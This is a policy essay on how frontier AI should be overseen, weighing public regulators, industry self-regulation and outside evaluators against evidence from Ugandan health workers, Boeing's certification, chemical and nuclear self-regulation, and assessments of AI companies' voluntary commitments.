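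Getting a law passed could take longer than any review. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), but Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. November's elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto by President Trump. They have at least 259 House seats, by Lau and colleagues' count, and would need 290 votes there for an override. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 Senate votes are probably achievable but an override would be hard. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

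California could act before the federal government. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state government's recommendations include a power to order a model shut down in an emergency and continuing oversight by independent evaluators. Both the outgoing and the incoming governor support the recommendations, and the legislature returns on December 7. Most of the large American developers are in California, so a state regulator could do much of what supporters of a national regulator want, unless the courts or Congress stopped it.

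The slow pace of legislation is also only a partial argument for voluntary bodies, because the executive branch already intervenes without a new law. Besides issuing the June directive, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block a deployment, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects that officials are relying on legally doubtful powers that were never designed for frontier AI and give companies no due process. A US statute would therefore replace improvised public control with a more predictable form of it.

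A statute could still go out of date, depending on what Congress writes into it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval. Sanders and Casar would have their department adjust its threshold every year, while Amodei would leave the thresholds to an agency. The last two approaches are more practical, since Congress would have to legislate only once, to decide who has the power and what it is for. But they also give officials more discretion, which is what the companies complained about in June.

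### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Sacks also objects that Anthropic and OpenAI want a regulator for their own benefit. He predicts "pure regulatory capture", in which an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates. In a September 13 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they already led the field and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said the threat of lawsuits and the demands of customers gave them good reasons to do so.

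A public regulator could favor large companies in several ways. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that newcomers could not afford to comply. A shortage of examiners could have the same effect. The newsletter writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, imagines a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and the wait for an appointment is nine months. A large company could survive that wait, but a start-up might run out of money. A waiting period that applied to everyone could also help whichever company is ahead by keeping the companies in their current order.

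Hot Air adds that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. Few newcomers would be covered despite this low threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover such a developer only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion.

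The October draft's high thresholds, court order and limits on state law would ease the burden on Anthropic as well as its rivals. The draft therefore does not look like an attempt to crush competitors with expensive rules, but it is evidence of another kind of capture, in which a company helps write rules that are too weak. Both kinds are reasons for Congress to write its own bill.

Sacks has a stronger case about the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. This does not show that METR's findings are biased, but a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would need strict rules on such ties. Government evaluators would avoid this problem, though some would no doubt hope for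 jobs at the companies they examined.

The risk of regulatory capture is a poor reason to prefer an industry-run body, since the companies would fund it and might sit on its board. Sacks does not prefer such a body, and calls the "self" in "self-regulatory" a fig leaf for a new government regulator. He would instead rely on each company to restrain itself, backed by product liability. Amodei would keep that liability even for companies that comply with the new rules, but does not think liability is enough. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

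### The facts in dispute

Supporters of a public regulator, an industry body, licensed verifiers and an international body disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. They also make conflicting predictions, which the history of other industries can help to test.

People who want to start with a public regulator worry that outside bodies will hire the specialists a government needs and make the government's shortage of them seem less urgent. Supporters of licensed verifiers and shared international testing expect governments to learn from outside experts and build on their work.

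Supporters of an industry body and the coalition that wrote to the Senate also disagree about what makes companies keep their promises. The supporters think rivals will watch each other and that each will accept limits if the others do. The coalition thinks only binding law will work. If the coalition is right, it matters whether agreements like the White House accord make a law easier to pass or make one seem unnecessary.

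The views differ on who would hold the regulator responsible. An industry body might answer to a supervising agency, a verifier to the government that licensed it, and an international body to its member states. A public regulator answers to courts and elected politicians, at least in a democracy, although the Commerce Department faced little scrutiny in June until after the event. In practice, accountability depends on whether the overseer punishes bad decisions.

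Many supporters of outside bodies, including Hassabis and the signatories of the White House accord, present voluntary arrangements as a possible first step toward binding rules. Supporters of a public regulator suspect that a temporary body would become permanent as it acquired staff, funding and allies.

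## Do outside bodies drain national capacity or build it?

An outside body that tests AI models may hire specialists away from the government. Even if nobody leaves, officials who only read other people's test results get no practice at testing. A finance ministry may also see no reason to fund a public laboratory when a private one exists. But outside bodies also train people who may later work for the government, and the government can use their published methods for free.

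If an outside body hires H people and a share p of them comes from the regulator, the total number of people checking the industry rises by H(1 − p), while the regulator loses pH. For example, if a new evaluator hired 40 people, a quarter of them from the EU's roughly 40-person unit overseeing the most capable models, there would be 30 more people checking AI, but the unit would lose 10, a quarter of its staff. Supporters of outside bodies would emphasize the overall gain, despite the loss that would concern supporters of a public regulator.

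This calculation assumes that the regulator cannot replace the staff it loses and that those staff do as much useful work in their new jobs as in their old ones. A randomized experiment in Uganda suggests that the first assumption can be realistic and the second can be badly wrong.

### The Uganda experiment

*The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) studies village health workers. In mid-2009 the Ugandan government tried to place two of these workers in every village. They worked part-time without pay, visiting homes with young children or pregnant women to provide checkups, advice and basic medicines. In the study area, the government found one suitable person in about half of the villages and never found two.

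A year later, one of the world's largest NGOs began to offer much the same service. Its health workers also earned about $19 a month in commission from selling household goods such as soap. The NGO entered 66 randomly chosen villages out of the 127 in the study, and the other 61 served as the comparison group. Before it arrived, 73 of the 127 villages had a government health worker and 54 had none. Surveys in May 2010 and December 2012 covered a fifth of the households with a child under five.

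The NGO recruited about one person in each village it entered. Where the government already had a health worker, the NGO hired that worker about half the time, so the number of government workers fell by 0.47 per village. In the formula, H was about 1 and p about a half, and the total number of health workers rose as expected, by about half a person per village. But the share of households that had received care from any health worker in the past year fell by 13.8 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

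The amount of care fell even though the number of workers rose, probably because the NGO paid its workers for selling goods and not for visiting the sick. Other studies that Deserranno and colleagues draw on suggest that a government volunteer spent about ten hours a week on health, while an NGO worker spent between 2.7 and 4.8. A village that gained one NGO worker and lost 0.47 of a volunteer would therefore have received between two fewer hours of care a week and about the same amount as before. This calculation is rough because the hours come from different groups of workers, but it gives a more useful rule than counting workers. Useful work increases only if each outside worker does more than p times as much of it as a government worker did, where p is the number of government workers lost for each outside worker gained.

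The effects on infant deaths depended on whom the NGO hired:

| Situation in the village | Change in households receiving care from any health worker | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker before the NGO came | Up 33.4 percentage points | Down 83.7 |
| The NGO hired the government worker | Down 23.7 points | Up 63.6 |
| The NGO hired someone else, and the government worker stayed | Up 7.0 points, which could be chance | Down 39.4 |

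These effects are very large for a few hours of visits a week. Deserranno and colleagues explain that villages with no health worker had no other modern medical care, and about 117 infants died there per 1,000 births. A village that lost its government worker to the NGO was about as badly off as if it had never had one.

The first row is an experimental result. The other two are weaker evidence, because the NGO did not choose at random whom to hire. It tended to hire the government worker in smaller villages, which may differ in other ways that affect infant deaths. The researchers adjusted for village size, wealth, nearby clinics and several other factors, but still call these two results descriptive.

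Even where there was no government health worker to hire, schooling suffered. The chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89 percent, and slightly fewer children attended. This is probably because the NGO gave part-time work to the teacher, one of the few other educated people in the village, but the researchers had no data on teachers to confirm it.

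The published version of the study, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025), *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, puts more weight on the supply of skilled people. In villages where skilled people were relatively plentiful, the NGO hired a second person and added to the government's service. In other villages, the same NGO offered the same pay and drained government capacity.

The study followed the villages for only two and a half years. Paid work might eventually draw more people into health care and so ease the shortage, but the NGO then expanded into all the villages, which left no comparison group to test this.

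### Pay gaps and competing employers

Ugandan volunteers earned nothing, so almost any wage would have tempted them. But Deserranno and colleagues note that the argument only requires outside bodies to pay more than the government, which they usually do. They cite estimates that the United Nations paid local staff about twice as much as the government did for similar work in Timor-Leste, three times as much in Kosovo and Haiti, ten times in Sierra Leone, 25 times in Liberia and 40 times in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The gap is often widest where skilled people are scarcest. Ashraf Ghani, who was Afghanistan's finance minister before he became its president, said international aid organizations had taken his best people within six months.

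The problem could get worse with several outside employers. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modeled a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire for its own projects. Hiring them helps those projects but leaves fewer competent officials for other projects in the country. A donor that funds most of the country's projects bears most of this loss, so the model predicts that it will hire fewer officials than a donor with one small project, which can ignore the loss.

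An earlier version of the paper, *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, tested the model against an index of the quality of government bureaucracies from 1982 to 2001. Quality tended to decline more in countries with many small donors, though this correlation may arise partly because donors multiply where a government is already failing. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, a later paper by Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, reports few harmful effects from having many donors, except in countries without adequate administrative capacity. That exception matters here because weak capacity is the usual reason for bringing in an outside body.

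AI evaluators have even less reason than donors to avoid draining national capacity. A donor needs a working ministry to maintain its clinics or roads after it leaves, but a private evaluator can deliver its report to a developer and collect its fee even if no government employs anyone who can understand it.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *State-Building* (2004) that outside donors can destroy a state's capacity even while they improve its services. Donors say they want to strengthen a government's ability to provide a service, but they also want the service to reach people quickly. These goals conflict because building up a ministry takes years, and donors have to show results to their own funders much sooner. Donors therefore tend to bring in their own staff and bypass the ministry, whose officials learn little and may leave to work for the donors.

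AI presents a similar temptation. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, it makes sense for people who already know how to test it to do so, and nobody will delay the launch so that civil servants can gain experience. But Fukuyama's argument holds only if the state had some capacity to lose or would otherwise have built it. In the Ugandan villages without a government health worker, the NGO had no effect on the number of government workers, and far fewer infants died.

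The Uganda study provides little evidence about budgets, because the central government did not know where its own health workers were and so could not move money in response. Deserranno and colleagues cite research in Ghana and on Chinese aid across Africa that found governments shifted resources away from regions that received aid projects. A government that knows a private laboratory is testing AI models could likewise shift its own testing budget elsewhere.

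### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

American aviation is an example of a government with money, legal power and its own experts handing work to the industry. Congress requires the FAA to delegate some aircraft certification to manufacturers. A unit inside Boeing does checks for the FAA, and although it is supposed to be independent of the rest of the company, its members work for Boeing.

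In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's 737 MAX airplanes crashed within five months. After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The airplane had passed certification. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, according to Good Morning America. A separate report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an employee who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

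House investigators found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The agency still employed people who could recognize a problem, so a loss of expertise does not fully explain its failures. Delegating work to Boeing had also given the company influence over the agency.

The FAA then took back one of the delegated tasks, issuing airworthiness certificates, which are the final confirmation that a finished airplane is safe to operate. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) compared the results over eight months, found them similar, and returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026. It argues that its inspectors can now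 spend more time looking for risks earlier in production. The comparison was a sensible test, but Boeing knew that the agency was watching and may be less careful in five years.

The FAA could do this because it still had inspectors who knew the work, and because it had always held the power to issue certificates. It also took back the easier task, since checking that a finished airplane matches an approved design is more routine than judging whether the design is safe, and the MAX's fatal flaw was in its design. In AI, a government institute could probably take over a standard test from a private evaluator at fairly short notice, but deciding which dangers to test for would be much harder if its staff had never done it.

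### The government institutes that test AI

The three best-known government testers of frontier AI differ widely in size:

| Institute | Staff | Budget | Pay | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | "Tiny", in AP's description | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Federal pay bands | Two directors left between April and July 2026 |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical (August 2025) | Roughly $80 million a year | Up to £145,000 below senior level | Interim director as of May 2026 |
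| AI Office, EU | More than 140, of whom over 40 work on safety (June 2026) | €46.5 million, in a 2025 comparison | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax | No permanent head of the safety unit from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 |

The British staff numbers and the European pay and budget come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British pay comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which gives a lower figure for the institute's staff, about 100, probably because it counts only technical staff.

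CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the least money of the three. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Ten million dollars would pay about fifty people at the top British salary, with nothing left for computing. This is a serious limit because low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, a warning from the British institute that MLex reports in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

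CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In October the administration planned to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Outside evaluators caused none of these changes. A government can drain its own institute through politics faster than any competitor could by offering higher pay.

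The EU has had more trouble recruiting staff than keeping them. Hiring takes months, candidates must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. In January 2026 the Commission finally chose a permanent head for the safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct AI safety experience, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Press counts in the summer were 36 or 37.

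It and the unit that handles regulation and compliance together employed 71 people in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the two units. A report discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

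Pay explains much of the shortage. Technical staff at leading developers can easily earn a million dollars a year or more, at least five times the top British salary below senior level and eight times the top of the European range. That gap is proportionally wider than the one between UN and government pay in Haiti, but narrower than the one in Liberia. CAISI's job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, cites a "severe shortage of candidates", which allows CAISI to skip some of the usual federal hiring steps. Many people at the British institute gave up multimillion-dollar offers to work there, but a regulator that depends on such sacrifices can expect many of its staff to stay only temporarily. Both the British institute's staff and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, use the phrase "tour of duty".

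The best-documented case of one tester hiring from another involves two governments. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the institute to the AI Office. The British institute has also recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google.

### Private evaluators and the supply of experts

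Comparable pay figures for private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are hard to find, as are counts of how many of their staff came from government, so the value of p for frontier AI is unknown. But Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the EU's unit. The signatories of the White House accord all need outside auditors, so wealthy employers are entering a small labor market at once, much as the NGO did in Uganda. Government testers are an obvious group for the new auditors to recruit from.

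Galdon Clavell and Magaard are more hopeful about the supply of evaluators, arguing that the ability to evaluate AI develops wherever someone requires evaluation and pays for it. A government study they cite found 524 British companies selling services to check AI systems in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Few of those people could test a frontier model, and in another survey they cite, only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had taken part in an audit. Still, software engineers can probably retrain faster than a poor village can produce more secondary-school graduates, so the shortage in AI may ease sooner than the one in Uganda.

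Outside bodies also supply governments with trained people. In 2025, alumni of programs at GovAI, a nonprofit research center, went to the British institute (UK AISI) and the US Senate, though others went to Google DeepMind. Methods are easier to share than people, and the UK AISI has released a free tool that saves computing time by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own center the following year. That help came from another government, but a nonprofit could give the same kind of advice, as METR does under its contract with the AI Office.

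There is little sign so far that private testing has taken money from public testing. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two years before 2026, long before the White House accord. A House committee has since unanimously backed a bill that would double that amount. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators. Congress has not yet settled that question through an appropriation. Whether private oversight also weakens Congress's will to pass laws is a separate question.

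### How far the Uganda result applies to AI

The experiment gives good reason to expect some poaching. The NGO wanted the same skills as the government, paid better and hired where few people were qualified, and the government could not replace those who left. In frontier AI, private evaluators and governments clearly want the same skills and few people have them, while governments can only partly replace staff who leave. If private evaluators also pay more, as seems likely, they will probably hire some of the governments' testers.

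Whether that does harm depends partly on what the testers would have done otherwise. Ugandan volunteers who turned down the NGO would mostly have kept volunteering while farming or running a small shop, but a government tester who turns down METR may well accept an offer from Anthropic or OpenAI the following year. In that case, the government would have lost the tester anyway, and METR's hiring keeps them in independent oversight. Deserranno and colleagues recommend that NGOs set wages with the local labor market in mind, but capping evaluators' pay could send more people to the developers.

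A home visit also helps only one household, while any government can use a published test of an AI model. An evaluator who leaves CAISI for a private organization could therefore still help CAISI, and Kenya too, unless the developer keeps the report confidential. AP notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them.

The dual role of the NGO's health workers is a more worrying parallel. The same people provided less care after they changed employers because they now earned money by selling soap. An evaluator paid by developers has a reason to spend more time on the tests developers want, such as those that help sell a product, and less on those a regulator would choose. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would address this better than counting them.

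Most countries are like the villages that had no health worker. Kenya, for example, has few or no frontier testers to lose, so an outside body could give it information it would not otherwise have. But that body could also draw people away from other services that need the same skills. If an international evaluator opened an office in Nairobi and paid international salaries, it might hire the computer scientists who teach at the universities or protect the government's networks. An evaluator could reduce the damage by testing models elsewhere, sending Kenya the results, and providing someone to train the officials who have to use them.

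The EU has more to lose, because a few resignations could remove much of its expertise in a particular risk. Evaluators could agree not to recruit from the AI Office for a time, or could lend it staff, though any later handover would have to settle where those staff would work. The AI Office could also become a better employer. Britain pays its testers more than ordinary civil servants and accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It has one of the largest government teams in the world, and also hundreds of private AI assurance companies. Britain may have enough skilled people for both the institute and the companies, as the better-supplied Ugandan villages did, but the institute also made itself easier to join.

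## Does self-regulation need the threat of law, and does it weaken that threat?

Self-regulation may depend on the threat of law, which is the prospect that the state will impose binding rules if voluntary ones fail. It may also weaken that threat. If companies promise to regulate themselves, legislators may conclude that they don't need to pass a law. Once a law looks unlikely, the companies have less reason to keep their promises.

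### Why voluntary rules may fail where they are most needed

In *Governance without a state*, the political scientists Börzel and Risse (2010) asked how much of a state such arrangements need to work. Börzel (2010) explains in *Governance with/out Government* that a company that joins a voluntary scheme bears costs it could have left to others, so it will usually join only if it expects the government to impose something it would like even less otherwise. That expectation also discourages it from breaking its word later.

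Governments have the opposite incentive. A government that can easily impose rules has little reason to give up some control by bargaining with companies. If it can't impose any, it may badly want their help, but it has reason to fear that they will end up controlling it. Voluntary arrangements should therefore work best under a moderately strong government, which can make a credible threat but lacks some of the money or expertise to regulate alone. Weaker states need voluntary rules more, but the rules are less likely to work there.

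Börzel suspects that this conclusion arose partly because researchers usually study rich democracies, and describes four possible substitutes for a government's threat. One is that companies may provide something themselves because they need it and no state will supply it. Multinationals in South Africa paid to fight HIV/AIDS for this reason, though some covered only employees and their families. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, but less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers.

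A foreign government or an international organization can also make the threat, for example by holding a multinational to its home country's law. Buyers can too, if they care how a company behaves and the company has a brand to protect, as when Western clothing companies signed a factory-safety accord in Bangladesh. Companies can also put pressure on each other, as South African mining companies do because one scandal can lower share prices across the industry.

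For AI, foreign law is the most promising of these substitutes. The EU can credibly threaten OpenAI with regulation in a way that Kenya can't, and Kenyans may get a safer model as a result. But this still depends on a strong state elsewhere, and that state will look for the dangers its own voters worry about. Buyers are a weaker substitute, because few of them can tell whether a developer tested a model properly. *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (Börzel 2012) is more cautious than earlier versions of the argument, and stresses that a state contributes more than the threat of imposed rules.

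Insurers are not on Börzel's list, but they could refuse to cover a careless developer. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable for what. That argument favors Freedman's organization, Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers as an alternative to insurers. It still seems right, because the threat that insurers pass on to developers comes from liability the courts already impose.

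### How much effort does it take to prevent a law?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled how companies respond to the threat of a law. In their model, people who want the law have to organize, inform themselves and lobby, which is expensive. Before they do, companies voluntarily adopt enough of what the law would require that campaigning for the rest is no longer worth the cost.

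A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a law would require an industry to do 100 units of safety work. Each unit costs the industry $1 million and is worth $3 million to the public. A campaign for the law costs its supporters $120 million and has an 80 percent chance of success. If the companies volunteer nothing, the expected gain from the campaign is 0.8 × 100 × $3 million, or $240 million, so the supporters go ahead. If the companies volunteer 50 units, a law would add only 50 more. The expected gain falls to $120 million, which only equals the cost of the campaign, so the supporters do not campaign. The companies have spent $50 million to avoid an expected cost of $80 million.

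If q is the campaign's chance of success, the minimum effort needed to prevent the campaign is 100 − 40/q units, or zero if that number is negative.

| Chance that a campaign produces a law (invented) | Units the companies volunteer | What that costs them | What they could expect to pay if they volunteered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 60 | $60 million | $100 million |
| 80 percent | 50 | $50 million | $80 million |
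| 50 percent | 20 | $20 million | $50 million |
| 40 percent or less | 0 | Nothing | Nothing, since nobody campaigns |

If a country's parliament cannot pass such a law, q is zero and the companies do nothing. They also do nothing when q is 40 percent, so a state can lose the benefit of its threat long before it loses the ability to legislate.

When campaigning becomes cheaper, companies have to volunteer more. If a scandal halved the cost of the campaign, the companies in the 80 percent row would have to volunteer 75 units instead of 50. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which makes it easier to organize.

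The public can benefit even when self-regulation prevents a law. In the 80 percent row, people get $150 million worth of safety without a campaign, whereas campaigning against companies that had volunteered nothing would have left them with an expected $120 million after costs. Both sides gain because neither pays for a fight over the law. But this depends on the companies keeping their promises. If they delivered fewer than 40 of the 50 units and nobody noticed, the public would have done better to campaign.

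In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) add boycotts to this kind of model and let events unfold over time. They find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Without a regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms companies. When there is a regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid public regulation, which benefits companies and harms activists.

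The risk that voluntary promises will block a law is greatest where legislators could pass one, such as in the US Congress or the California legislature. A country with no prospect of a law loses little by accepting what companies offer, although they are unlikely to offer much.

### Responsible Care

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry adopted a program called Responsible Care. The American industry association required its members to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and other matters. But in the program's early years, no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

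*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the government. The program had attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and its members improved more slowly than companies outside it. Most likely, companies could benefit from the program's reputation without paying for improvements, which appealed most to those with the worst records.

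The program may have done more to improve safety than to reduce pollution, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later found that membership was associated with fewer accidents. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, which can stop production and kill their workers, whereas emissions mostly harm people who live nearby.

Chemical companies had reason to worry about the law in these years, since the United States had an environmental regulator and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. This general threat was not enough to make the members keep these particular promises, because nobody tied it to the promises by checking whether members kept them. Most AI developers' commitments have the same weakness.

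### Self-policing and inspection

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a study of air pollution, used records from 1993 to 2003 to examine which industrial facilities improved after committing to police themselves, and what regulators did to make those commitments work.

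Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-police if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Inspections were not assigned at random, so other differences between the facilities may explain part of this. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

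If Short and Toffel's result carries over to AI, routine inspection is more useful than an occasional ultimatum. The United States has mostly relied on ultimatums. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to work with the government on its releases while it was under an export-control order. Short and Toffel would expect a company to keep that kind of promise less reliably. No American agency regularly inspects developers, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to do so only since August.

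### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power is probably the best example of self-regulation that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Teams that include experts borrowed from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, so the head of the worst plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

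Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO wasn't solely responsible, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to why the companies cooperated. They expected another serious accident at any plant to turn the public and the government against all of them.

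Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner took the criticism seriously only after the commission acted. In 1987 the commission found that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left.

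AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. They are also few in number. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping each other, while AI developers compete for the same customers. No American regulator has standing authority to shut down a model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

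### Do voluntary rules reduce support for a law?

In the model, companies prevent a law by making real improvements. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether modest promises are enough to prevent one in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental laws.

In the experiments described in Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about a voluntary alternative and answered again. The alternative was either demanding (70 percent recycled content in plastic containers) or weak (30 percent), and either all or only half of the companies in the industry had joined.

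Support for the law fell in all three groups, especially if every company had joined. The researchers then used the answers to simulate political contests over regulation:

| Voluntary rules in the simulation | How often the side that wants a law prevails |
|---|---|
| None | 68 percent |
| Weak, but every company joins | 16 percent |
| Demanding, and every company joins | 4 percent |

A weak program that included everyone in the industry cut the chance of a law by 52 percentage points. Making that program demanding cut the chance by only 12 more points. Demanding rules that only part of the industry adopted made little difference. An industry that wants to avoid a law would therefore do better to get every member into a weak program than to get half of them to adopt demanding rules.

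The experiments undermine the optimistic part of Maxwell and colleagues' model. The public gains from a deal only if it judges the companies' effort correctly, and people in the experiments paid more attention to how many companies had joined than to how much effort they made. Companies may therefore be able to avoid a law by making commitments that benefit the public much less than the law would.

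The simulated percentages probably exaggerate the effect in real politics. Participants answered immediately after reading a description, and no campaigner told them that 30 percent was too little. Answering the same question twice may also have encouraged some to change their answers. But the effect could be larger for AI, because hardly anyone can tell a demanding test of a frontier model from an easy one, whereas almost anyone can understand recycled content.

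### How well AI companies have kept their promises

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) calls companies' voluntary commitments the operative form of governance for the most capable AI systems. Several groups have tried to measure how substantial these commitments are or how well companies keep them.

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had kept its promises. The average score was 53 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of them scoring zero.

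A company could keep a promise without publishing evidence, and it has good reason to be discreet about security. Some commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the public could check than of what the companies did. They also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

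At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model came too close to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

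Publishing a safety framework did not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had broken a commitment. Lack of knowledge only partly explains the low scores, because a company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

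The most recent scores are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, including whether they had kept certain voluntary commitments.

| Assessment | What it graded | Evidence up to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments | December 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | 53% (average) | Apple, 13% |
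| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published frameworks | 2025 | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |
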